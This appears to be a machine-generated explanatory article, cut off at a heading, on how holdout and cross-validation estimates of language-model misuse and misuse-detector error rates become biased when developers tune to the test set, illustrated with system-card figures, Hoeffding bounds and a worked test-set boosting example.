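# Holdout and cross-validation estimates of language model misuse when developers tune to the test distribution

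## What a held-out error rate promises, and on what conditions

A holdout estimate is an error rate that developers measure on examples they kept out of a system's training. The method goes back to research on character recognition around 1960, and most of machine learning now depends on it. Before releasing a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, companies use holdout estimates to judge, among other things, how often the model will help someone who wants to do harm. It might, for instance, explain how to make a weapon or write material for a covert propaganda campaign.

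Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Many also add a misuse detector, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones. Neither measure works every time, so a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to estimate how often they fail. Testing on held-out prompts gives an estimate, but whether it holds for the people who later use the system depends on where the prompts came from and how the developer used earlier scores.

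### The basic misuse test

The developer collects harmful requests, sends each one to the model and records the response. A judge, either a person or another language model with written rules, marks each response as a violation of the rules or as acceptable. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains a typical example. Anthropic tested single requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of responses that did not facilitate harm. That share was 94.67% through the API, the interface for programmers, and 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer site, so the violation rates were 5.33% and 0.47%.

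Both tests used the same model, but only the claude.ai test included a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. That prompt was a nearly final version of the one customers would get. A violation rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, instructions and filters, and changing any of these makes a new system with its own rate. Anthropic ran both tests without the further safeguards it applies in production, such as real-time monitoring, so neither figure is the rate for the full product. A model could also achieve a violation rate of zero by refusing every request, so Anthropic tests harmless requests on the same subjects too. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of those through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai.

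The judge's mistakes affect the measured rate. If 5% of a model's responses are violations, and the judge misses one violation in ten and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable responses, the measured rate will average 6.4%. More prompts will not bring that average closer to 5%. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to find more kinds of failure. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. The grading flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, although many of them actively discouraged drug use. A margin of error based on the number of prompts does not account for these mistakes.

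### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their examples into three sets. The system learns from the training set, which for a language model includes the huge body of text from its first phase of training and, later, harmful requests paired with good refusals. Developers keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose between versions of the system. For example, they might use it to pick the wording of a system prompt, or the score above which a misuse detector blocks a request. They keep the test set out of both training and tuning, and use it only to estimate the error rate of the finished system. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends this split for ordinary practice.

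A developer who compares two candidate models on a "test set" and releases the better one has used it as a validation set, whatever its name, and needs other prompts to get an unbiased estimate of the released model's error rate.

Developers hold examples back because a system can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares this to a student who memorises the answers to past exams, gets full marks if the same questions come up again, and freezes when the questions are new. Similarly, a misuse filter could store the 1,000 test prompts and block exactly those. Its measured violation rate would be zero, but it would stop no other harmful request.

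*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the split between training and test data to work at Bell Labs, where in 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner and collected 1,800 handwritten characters, 36 from each of 50 writers. They could not reproduce the results that Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs had reported for a recognition method, and Bledsoe asked them for the data. He trained on the characters of 40 writers and tested on those of the other ten, possibly the first time anyone had used such a split, and got an error rate of about 60%. Highleyman wrote the first formal study of these splits in his 1961 dissertation. He then left the field, and researchers largely forgot his data.

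The practice came back in the late 1980s, partly for funding reasons. US agencies had become reluctant to fund artificial intelligence because its results had so often fallen short of what researchers promised. Charles Wayne, who managed a speech recognition programme at the defence research agency DARPA, responded by enlisting the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create shared datasets and by grading success on them. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online, which researchers quickly adopted because it let them compare results on the same tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how such tests then grew from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models.

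The method also suited engineers because it requires no theory of the system under test. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, sums up the rule for the training set as "anything goes". The test works the same way whether a model has ten parameters or a trillion. This is a large advantage with language models, because nobody can derive their failure rates from their design. Statisticians advised locking the test set away until the end, but Hardt observes that machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet.

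### True error, measured error and the two conditions

The measured error rate is a stand-in for another number. The true error rate is the share of prompts that would produce a violation if the developer could go on drawing prompts from the same source forever. In symbols, let Z equal 1 when a prompt leads to a violation and 0 when it does not. The true rate R is the expected value of Z over the whole source. The measured rate, R̂, is the average of Z over the n prompts in the test set:

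R̂ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / n

A developer can't calculate R exactly from a finite set of prompts. But if the system is already fixed when the developer draws the test prompts, each prompt is like a coin toss that comes up "violation" with probability R. The fraction of violations is then an unbiased estimate of R, which means that it may be too high or too low in any one test, but the errors would average out to zero over many repeated tests. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that testing a fixed classifier therefore amounts to estimating a mean.

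This argument depends on two conditions. The first, "freshness", is that the system must not depend on the test prompts, so nobody may have trained it on them, adjusted it to them or chosen it for its score on them. The name follows Hardt and Recht, who call such a test set a fresh sample. The second, "match", is that the test prompts must come from the distribution that the estimate is about.

The coin-toss argument fails when the prompts are not fresh, however many there are. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), the standard bound on the gap between measured and true error applies to a predictor fitted on one dataset and tested on a second, independent one, but not to a predictor scored on the same data it was fitted on. The filter with the stored list is an extreme case, since its measured error rate is zero whatever its true rate.

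Match determines what a held-out error rate estimates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology once released handwritten digits in two parts, with training digits from Census Bureau employees and test digits from high school students. An error rate on those test digits estimates the error on students' handwriting. The makers of MNIST, a famous dataset of digits, mixed the two sources before splitting them again, so an error rate on MNIST estimates the error on that mixture. Neither rate estimates the error on handwriting from other groups, such as doctors.

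In a misuse test, the test distribution is the source or process that supplies the test prompts, and the use distribution is the prompts the system will receive after release, including attempts at misuse. The two would be certain to match if the test prompts were a random sample of the use distribution. No such sample exists for a new system before release, so developers write prompts, buy them, generate them with other models, or take them from the traffic of older systems.

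Both problems were known before the language model era. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorts their complaints about evaluation into 22 recurring concerns. These include two failures of freshness, training on evaluation data and overfitting through repeated use of a test set, as well as mismatches between test data and the intended conditions of use.

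Tuning is any choice that a developer makes to improve a score. Different choices put different conditions at risk:

| What the developer does | Condition at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on test prompts or close copies of them (contamination) | Freshness | The model may have learned the right response to those prompts only |
| Rewrites a filter or system prompt after reading failures on the test set | Freshness | The repair may cover the failures on the page and little else |
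| Picks settings, or the version to release, by test-set score | Freshness | The winner may owe part of its score to luck with those prompts |
| Tests one version after another on the same prompts and lets the scores guide the work (adaptive reuse) | Freshness | Each score carries some information about the test set into the next version |
| Trains or tunes on different prompts from the same source as the test set | Match | Errors fall for that source and may not fall for the use distribution |

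The choice in the last row leaves the estimate valid for the test distribution but may widen the distribution gap, which is the difference between the true error rates on the use distribution and on the test distribution.

Both conditions come up in developers' own documents. One set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of difficult conversations, built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The scores can show whether one model handles hard cases better than another, but they can't be used to predict the number of violations per thousand ordinary conversations, and OpenAI does not present them as a prediction of that number.

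Another test in the same document uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacker models generated a fixed set of them under instructions to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used for training data, which helps keep those prompts new to GPT-6 Astra. But the prompts depend on the older models, because the attackers targeted them, and OpenAI says that these models' lower refusal rates are to be expected. A new model with just as many weaknesses in different places could therefore also score better than they do on this set. Dependence between system and prompts can thus raise a measured rate as well as lower it.

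### How far off a valid estimate can be

Suppose that both conditions hold. The measured rate will still differ somewhat from the true one, because another 1,000 prompts from the same source would have produced a slightly different count. Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that limits the difference. It assumes n independent outcomes, each between 0 and 1, with the same mean R. In the version that *AutoSpec* (2024) sets out, for any margin ε,

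P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability, over the random draw of the test prompts, that the measured rate misses the true rate by ε or more. The right side shrinks very fast as n grows. It does not depend on anything about the system, including its size, training and true error rate, which is what "anything goes" means formally.

To get a margin with 95% confidence, set the right side equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

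ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 1,000 prompts, ε is the square root of ln(40)/2,000, or about 0.043. For one fixed system and 1,000 independent prompts, the measured violation rate therefore lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. This means that among many test sets of this size, at most one in twenty would give a larger error. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many prompts, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

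These margins are wide for systems that seldom fail. If Anthropic's 5.33% had come from 1,000 independent prompts, Hoeffding's bound would place the true rate between about 1% and 9.6%. The bound is loose when violations are rare because it has to hold for every possible true rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The usual approximation for proportions, 1.96 times √(R̂(1 − R̂)/n), gives a margin of only about 1.4 points in the same case. A simpler argument, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses in a different setting, works for a test with no violations. A system with true error rate ε makes no errors on n independent examples with probability at most exp(−εn). For 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.3%, that probability is about 5%, so finding no violations in 1,000 prompts supports the claim that the true rate is below roughly 0.3%.

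Developers rarely test one system. They may have 100 candidates, with different training mixtures or filter settings, and want margins that hold for all of them together. The tool for this is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one bad event is no greater than the sum of the chances of each. With k systems, the probability that any of the k measured rates misses by ε or more is at most

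2k · exp(−2nε²)

For k = 100 and n = 1,000, setting this equal to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 4,000 / 2,000), or about 0.064. With 95% confidence, all 100 measured rates then lie simultaneously within 6.4 points of their true rates, including the rate for whichever candidate the developer releases. Testing more systems widens the margin slowly, since k enters only through its logarithm. With 10,000 candidates, the margin would be about 8 points.

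The calculation assumes that the developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any score. Hardt and Recht state the result for k fixed predictors and a sample that is fresh with respect to all of them. If the first candidate's score influences the design of the second, the test set is no longer fresh for the second, and the 6.4-point figure is no longer justified.

### Why 1,000 prompts can count as 50

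Hoeffding's inequality also requires the outcomes to be independent. Misuse tests often don't meet this requirement, because writing new harmful prompts is laborious and rewording existing ones is easy. A developer may start from 50 requests and have a language model reword each one 20 times, which makes 1,000 prompts. If the model being tested refuses one wording of a request for a particular poison, it will probably refuse the other 19, so they add little information.

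Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. Let every request appear in m versions, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two versions of one request. Then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If rewording changes the outcome so much that ρ is zero, the effective sample size is the full 1,000 prompts. It falls to about 95 when ρ is 0.5, and to 50 when ρ is 1 and all versions of a request succeed or fail together. Hoeffding's inequality can still be used if it is applied to requests instead of prompts, because the average outcome over the 20 versions of a request is still between 0 and 1, and the 50 averages are independent if the 50 requests are. With n = 50 the margin is 19 percentage points, compared with 4.3 in the naive calculation.

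Near-copies within the test set make the measured rate less certain than it looks, but they do not bias it if the original requests are a fair sample. A near-copy of a test prompt in the training set breaks freshness and tends to push the measured rate down. Dhar and colleagues list the two problems separately, the first as violated independence assumptions in statistical tests and the second as dependencies between training and test data. Translation and repetition also cause the first problem, because neither translating a request into seven languages nor running one prompt seven times produces seven independent draws.

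Bledsoe's experiment already had this structure. His ten test writers supplied 360 characters, but one person's letters resemble each other, so the test had far fewer than 360 independent observations of how well the method would read a new writer. Anthropic's test for influence operations is a current example. A simulated user tries to draw the model into a manipulation campaign over several turns. Policy experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics, and a language model plays the part. The test contains 16 scenarios, each of which produced 10 conversations.

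Hoeffding's margin would be about 11 points if the 160 conversations were independent draws, but 34 points if the 10 conversations within each scenario always ended alike, because there would then be only 16 observations. The appropriate margin depends on which distribution the estimate describes. All 160 conversations count towards an estimate of the model's behaviour in exactly those 16 scenarios, because only the conversations vary, but if the estimate is about influence operations generally, the scenarios are themselves a small sample.

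## Cross-validation and the bias from choosing the best score

Harmful prompts take work to write, and a system can't learn from the ones a developer sets aside for testing. In cross-validation, developers train several systems and use each prompt to train some of them and test another. They also use cross-validation to choose between versions of a system, and the winning version's score then tends to overstate how well it performs.

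### k-fold cross-validation step by step

Suppose a developer has 500 prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless, and wants to train a misuse detector. In 5-fold cross-validation, the developer

1. shuffles the prompts and divides them into five parts, or folds, of 100;
2. trains a detector on four of the folds and counts its errors on the remaining one;
3. repeats this until each fold has served once as the test fold;
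4. averages the five error rates.

| Test fold | Training folds | Errors on 100 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |

The detectors made 50 errors on 500 prompts, so the estimated error rate is 10%. The developer normally discards all five and trains a final detector on all 500 prompts. The five detectors each learned from only 400, so the 10% is probably a little too high for the final one. Cawley and Talbot (2010) mention this pessimistic bias in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Using more folds reduces the bias because each detector learns from more prompts, such as 450 with ten folds. In the extreme case, leave-one-out cross-validation, the developer trains 500 detectors and tests each on the single prompt left out of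 its training.

Every step that learns from the data has to happen inside the cross-validation loop. If the detector relies on a list of suspicious words, and the developer compiles that list from all 500 prompts before starting cross-validation, each test fold has already influenced the detector it is supposed to test. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) describes this mistake in genetics, where researchers first picked the most informative genes from the full dataset. The resulting error estimates could be close to zero even when the two classes did not differ.

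### What the average estimates

A holdout test of a finished system estimates that system's error rate. The 10% above comes from five detectors that the developer has thrown away, so it's less clear what that figure estimates.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) distinguishes two errors that cross-validation might estimate. The first is the true error of the model that the developer trained on the data in hand, which is usually the one developers want. The second is the average true error of all the models that the same training method would produce from other datasets of the same size and source. Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression fitted by least squares with normally distributed noise of constant variance, cross-validation estimates the average better than it estimates the error of the developer's own model.

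Their short proof uses a classical result that, given the inputs, the fitted model's coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between the fitted line and the data. In this setting the model's true error depends only on the coefficients and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the two are also independent. If two researchers collected outcomes for the same inputs, each researcher's cross-validation result would be as good a guide to the other's model as to their own.

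No such theorem covers the neural networks that developers use as misuse detectors. In simulations with logistic regression, a simple classifier, Bates and colleagues found that the estimate correlated only weakly with the error of the specific model. This matters little when training is stable, because the models that training could produce then have similar error rates.

Training is not always stable. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, trained filters for image generators on prompts that were 99.5% Standard American English and 0.5% other dialects. They ran the training ten times with different random seeds and recorded each filter's accuracy on the group of prompts it handled worst. The average was 84.6%, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points, because some runs collapsed. That average would be a poor guide to the one filter a developer released. It is safer to test the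 final filter on prompts that were not used to build it. *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study, also advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one particular trained classifier.

### Why the usual margin of error is too narrow

The 500 outcomes in the example aren't independent, because each detector judged all 100 prompts in its fold, and any two of the five detectors had 300 of their 400 training prompts in common. Treating the outcomes as independent anyway gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 2.6 points.

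Let a₁ be the variance of a single outcome, a₂ the covariance between two outcomes in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two outcomes in different folds. With n prompts and k folds, the variance of the average is

a₁/n + ((n/k − 1)/n) · a₂ + ((n − n/k)/n) · a₃

The usual calculation keeps only the first term, which in the example is 0.09/500, or 0.00018. The multipliers on a₂ and a₃ are 0.198 and 0.8, about 100 and 400 times the 1/500 on a₁, so even a tiny covariance has a large effect. If a₂ and a₃ were both 0.0003, which is a correlation of about 0.003 between outcomes, the true variance would be 2.7 times the usual figure.

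Bates and colleagues found an error of that size in a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which carried information. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A researcher can't simply estimate the missing covariances from the same run, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that one run of cross-validation can't supply an estimate of its own variance that is unbiased for every data source.

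Bates and colleagues propose measuring the error of cross-validation directly. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the others, and compare the result with the error rate on the fold they set aside. They repeat this over many random splits and subtract the part of the difference that comes from that fold's limited size. In their simulations, the corrected intervals were roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the standard ones and usually came much closer to the intended coverage.

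More recently, O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derived an exact formula for the variance at any sample size. It follows the two roles of each example, which adds to the average when it serves as a test case and also changes the models that judge other examples. For k-fold cross-validation, the leading part of the variance is

(V + T + 2C) / n

V is the variance from examples in their role as test cases, T is the variance from their role as training data, and C is the covariance between the two. The usual standard error estimates V/n and leaves out (T + 2C)/n. Because C can be negative, the omitted part can have either sign, so the usual margin is sometimes too wide.

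The omitted part is zero, to leading order, when the developer reports the same smooth loss that training minimised. A misuse detector rarely meets this condition, because developers report the share of wrong labels but train the detector on a different measure. In one of O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, which measured the squared error of predicted probabilities, the omitted part made up 45% of the leading variance.

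The theory also changes the advice on how many folds to use. O'Connell and Speiser show that the leading variance does not depend on k under mild conditions, and that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme as long as more training data does not make the estimate more variable. This contradicts the common claim that leave-one-out estimates vary a lot because their training sets overlap almost completely. Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles reduces only the noise from the shuffling. If five repetitions all give about 10%, the shuffle hardly matters, but another 500 prompts might still give a quite different result.

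Misuse detectors are one exception, because developers often report their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares only pairs of prompts in the same fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons, and an intermediate number of folds can be best.

### Which systems developers can retrain k times

Cross-validation takes k training runs, which is practical for many safeguards. Kim and colleagues built their filters from DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained 17 configurations with ten seeds each on a single graphics card. These 170 runs were a minor part of the project's roughly 160 hours of computing, most of which went to generating images. Probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, usually take even less computing to train because the language model itself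 stays fixed. Developers can also retrain a judge that learned from human labels. If the judge is a general model with written rules, they can redraft the rules using each set of training folds.

Training a large language model five times to measure its violation rate would be far too expensive, so developers train it once and test it on one set of held-out prompts. The result describes the model they intend to release, which avoids the problem that Bates and colleagues raise, but it does not show how much the rate would change if they trained the model again. Dividing the held-out prompts into five parts and testing the same model on each would not show this either, since the average over the parts is the same as the rate on the whole set.

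### The best of 20 equal versions

Developers use both cross-validation and single validation sets to choose between versions, and choosing the version with the best score introduces another bias. Suppose a developer tests 20 system prompts on the same 500 validation prompts, and each version has a true violation rate of 5%. Each version would produce 25 violations on average, but some would produce more and others fewer by chance. The standard deviation of a single measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or 0.97 percentage points.

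The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The best-scoring version should therefore show a violation rate of about 5 − 1.87 × 0.97, or 3.2%. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of violations gives 3.3%.) The developer would see about 16 violations instead of 25 and might credit the wording of the system prompt for the difference. On 500 new prompts from the same source, the expected rate for that version would still be 5%.

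Each version's score was unbiased before the developer looked at the results. Picking the lowest score introduces bias, because a low score is partly due to luck. The union bound from the previous section still applies to the chosen version if the developer fixed all 20 versions in advance, but its margin would be 8.2 points, and it doesn't move the estimate back up towards 5%.

The 3.2% assumes that the versions fail independently, which is unlikely for 20 variants of one model facing the same prompts. A prompt that gets past one version will often get past the others. If the validation set happens to contain few such prompts, all 20 scores fall together, and this shared luck gives no version an advantage. Only the luck that is particular to each version affects the choice. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two versions, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

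| Versions | Validation prompts | Correlation ρ | Expected best score (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.9 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 4.1% |

Correlation between the scores does not make each score more precise. Even with ρ at 0.9, the winner's score can be off by a point or more because the validation set as a whole was easy or hard.

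The bias is much larger with small datasets and flexible methods. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 random features that had no connection to the class labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the score of the best setting. The estimated error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for the kind with one setting to tune, and on 38% for the kind with two. On independent data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

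### Nested cross-validation

A separate test set avoids this bias, if the developer has enough prompts for one. Nested cross-validation does the same job when prompts are scarce. With the 500 labelled prompts and 20 candidate settings for the detector, the developer

1. divides the prompts into five outer folds and sets one of them aside;
2. divides the other 400 prompts into five inner folds, cross-validates all 20 settings on them, and picks the setting with the lowest error;
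3. trains a detector with that setting on all 400 prompts and tests it once on the outer fold set aside in step 1;
4. repeats steps 1 to 3 for the other outer folds and averages the five outer error rates.

To build the detector for release, the developer repeats the search in step 2 on all 500 prompts, then trains on all of them with the winning setting. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes this last step. A developer can easily make the mistake of releasing one of the five outer detectors instead.

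In nested cross-validation, the scores that guide the choice never enter the final average error, so lucky inner scores can't lower it. Varma and Simon found that its estimate came very close to the error on independent data, whether or not the classes really differed. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports the same result on random noise at every sample size tested, for both nested cross-validation and a plain train/test split.

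The five outer rounds may pick five different settings, so the average estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the search, rather than that of any one setting. The procedure also takes more compute. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of training runs in the inner searches as the product of outer folds, inner folds and settings, which is 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 here. That is feasible for a probe or a small detector.

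Bates and colleagues also use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different method. Theirs has an inner and an outer loop too, but it corrects the width of the margin, whereas the procedure above corrects the bias from tuning. The tuning procedure was in use before it had this name. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, it is the same as one that the statistician Mervyn Stone had already defined, which Cawley and Talbot date to 1974.

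### When tuning picks a worse system

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias from the estimate for the chosen system, but it doesn't ensure that the system was a good choice. In the example of 20 equal versions, the choice did no harm because all the versions had the same true rate. When the true rates differ, a lucky score can lead the developer to release a worse version.

Cawley and Talbot showed how this happens during a search. They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples from a known source, so they could compute any classifier's true error. For each dataset, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its 4-fold cross-validation error. On average, the true error fell at first too, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise slowly while the cross-validation error kept falling. The search had begun to fit what Cawley and Talbot call the "meaningless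 statistical peculiarities of the sample". They conclude that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a score used for choosing. Noise can put a worse version first, whereas a score that is two points too high for every version leaves the ranking unchanged.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines how often this happens in practice by reanalysing seven collections of published tuning runs. In each run, researchers tried many settings for a learning algorithm and recorded the validation error and the error on a separate test set. At any point in a run, the current pick is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the test error of the current pick minus the lowest test error of any pick up to that point. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any pick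 up to that point had achieved over the first or default setting.

Suppose a detector starts with a test error of 10%, the search later picks settings with an error of 6%, and its final pick has an error of 7%. Overtuning is one percentage point, and relative overtuning is 1/4, because the search lost a quarter of its best four-point gain. If the final pick had a test error of 11%, relative overtuning would be 5/4, and the developer would have done better to keep the original settings. Schneider and colleagues call overtuning severe when this ratio is above 1.

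They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and severe overtuning in about 10%. In about 70% of runs the ratio was below 0.1. These shares leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no pick improved test performance over the starting point by at least 0.001, on scales such as accuracy that run from 0 to 1. The ratio is unstable or undefined for those runs because its denominator is at or near zero. The excluded runs include any in which the default was the best pick and the search only made things worse, so the 10% is not the share of all searches that end up worse than they began. Overtuning varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while two had some in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

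Schneider and colleagues distinguish overtuning from the gap between the winner's validation error and its test error. The 20 equal versions have a gap of 1.8 points and no overtuning. A developer who only wants the best available system can tolerate the gap, but it is the main problem for one who wants to publish a violation rate or decide whether that rate is low enough for release.

More reliable validation scores reduce both. In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 settings, the odds of overtuning were about 38% lower with five repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation than with a single split, and about 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. None of these runs tuned a misuse detector or a language model's refusals, so the percentages may not carry over to safeguards. The runs also used random search, which chose settings without using earlier scores. Developers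 who read the failures of one version before writing the next add a further bias, which is discussed in the next section.

### Keeping paraphrases on the same side

All of these methods assume that the prompts in a test fold are new to the system. Random shuffling does not ensure this when the data include several wordings of the same request. The developer can solve this problem with grouped folds, which keep each group of related prompts in a single fold.

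Kim and colleagues took 4,616 prompts for image generators in Standard American English, 2,216 of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each in five other dialects, such as Jamaican English and Chicano English. They then tested existing filters on each version. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English.

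Kim and colleagues trained their own filters on 90% of the data and tested them on the other 10% to find out whether better training data would close such gaps. They split the data by original prompt, kept all six versions of each prompt on the same side, and confirmed that the two sides shared no original prompt and no identical text. If they had shuffled all 27,696 prompts individually, the chance that all five other versions of a test prompt also landed in the test set would have been 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Almost every test prompt would therefore have had a reworded copy in the training set, and a filter could have scored well by recognising scenes it had already seen.

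The rule of keeping paraphrases together works for k folds as well as for a single split. In nested cross-validation, it has to apply to both loops. If paraphrases cross between the inner folds, the search will favour settings that make the model memorise. If they cross between the outer folds, the final estimate is too low, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that nesting can't correct this.

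On the grouped split, a filter trained only on Standard American English averaged 95.0% accuracy, but 68.2% on the group it handled worst. Training on equal shares of all six varieties raised worst-group accuracy to 99.95%. Kim and colleagues attribute the near-perfect score to a real difference between harmful and harmless content, since the split rules out memorised paraphrases as an explanation.

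The harmful prompts came from an existing collection of risky prompts. The harmless ones began as photo captions, which a language model had expanded into dense lists of keywords about lighting, lenses and texture. A filter could therefore do well on the test set by separating the two sources by style, without learning much about harm. The split does not rule out this explanation, because both sides of it contain prompts from the same two sources.

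The right groups therefore depend on what should be new to the system. Bledsoe's split by writer tested his method on new people's handwriting. A developer can group by request to test how a detector handles new wordings, or by attack method to test how it handles new kinds of attack. Grouping by data source, known as leave-one-dataset-out, tests whether a detector has learned more than the style of its sources.

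## Repeated testing on one test set

Developers rarely choose all the versions they will test before testing begins. Suppose a model breaks the rules on 6% of 1,000 test prompts. The developer adds a paragraph about weapons to the system prompt, and the rate falls to 5.4%. A stricter paragraph gives 5.7%, so the developer goes back to the milder one and turns to questions about drugs. Each score affects what the developer tries next, so every version after the first depends on the test prompts.

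This kind of adaptive reuse can bias the estimate even if the developer never reads a test prompt, because the scores alone carry information about the test set. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where a team's public score can keep improving while its model's true performance does not. Companies that check each change on an internal benchmark before release run the same risk.

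### What changes when scores guide the work

For k systems fixed in advance and n independent prompts, the union bound gives a margin of error that grows as √(log k / n). When developers use earlier test results to choose the next system, the error grows as √(k/n) in the worst case. Mania, Miller and colleagues explain the difference in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) by counting the systems a developer might end up testing.

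With 1,000 prompts, a score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 violations. If the scores so far determine the developer's next version, the second version can be any of 1,001 systems, one for each possible first score, and the tenth can be any of 1,001⁹. The developer tests only ten systems, but which ten depends on the test set, so a valid margin has to cover all the possibilities. The logarithm of 1,001⁹ is nine times the logarithm of 1,001, so for k versions and n prompts, the square root in the margin contains k log n instead of log k. For ten versions and 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin is about 18 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points for ten versions fixed in advance.

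That margin is a ceiling on the error. A developer can produce errors of the order of √(k/n) with a very simple procedure.

### A majority vote of random classifiers

Suppose a hidden test set contains 1,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and the developer of a misuse detector sees only the accuracy of each submission. The developer

1. writes k classifiers that label prompts at random, for instance by a scrambled calculation on the text, so that a given prompt always gets the same label from a given classifier;
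2. submits each one and notes its accuracy;
3. flips every classifier that scored below 50%, so that its "harmful" becomes "harmless" and the reverse;
4. submits a final classifier that gives each prompt the label chosen by most of the k.

A random classifier gets 500 prompts right on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.8. After the flipping, every score is at least 500, and the average is about 512.6, or 51.26% of the test prompts.

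The vote adds up these small advantages. With k = 100, correct votes on a prompt outnumber wrong ones by about 2.5 on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is 10. The majority is therefore right with probability Φ(0.25), or about 60%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. In general the expected score is about

Φ(√(2k / πn))

and while k is much smaller than n, this is close to 1/2 + √(k/n)/π.

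| Random classifiers (k) | 95% margin for k systems fixed in advance | Vote's score on the 1,000 test prompts | Vote's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 99% | 50% |

The vote's true accuracy stays at 50% because the classifiers' labels are random and unrelated to harm, so their majority label for a new prompt is equally likely to be right or wrong. The margins in the second column are valid for the k random classifiers, which the developer fixed before seeing any score, but not for the vote, which is the only submission that depends on earlier results.

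In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack. Their version discards the classifiers that score below half instead of flipping them, which makes the vote somewhat weaker, but they prove that the vote's bias also grows as √(k/n). With 1,000 prompts, rounding scores to whole percentages would not be enough to stop the attack, because the proof only needs scores accurate to within 1/√n, or about three percentage points.

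Mania and colleagues point out that the coin-toss attack resembles the ordinary practice of combining models that scored well into an ensemble. When developers use test scores to pick real models for an ensemble, its test score reflects both true improvement and the bias in the table, and developers can't tell from that score how much comes from each.

### Thresholdout

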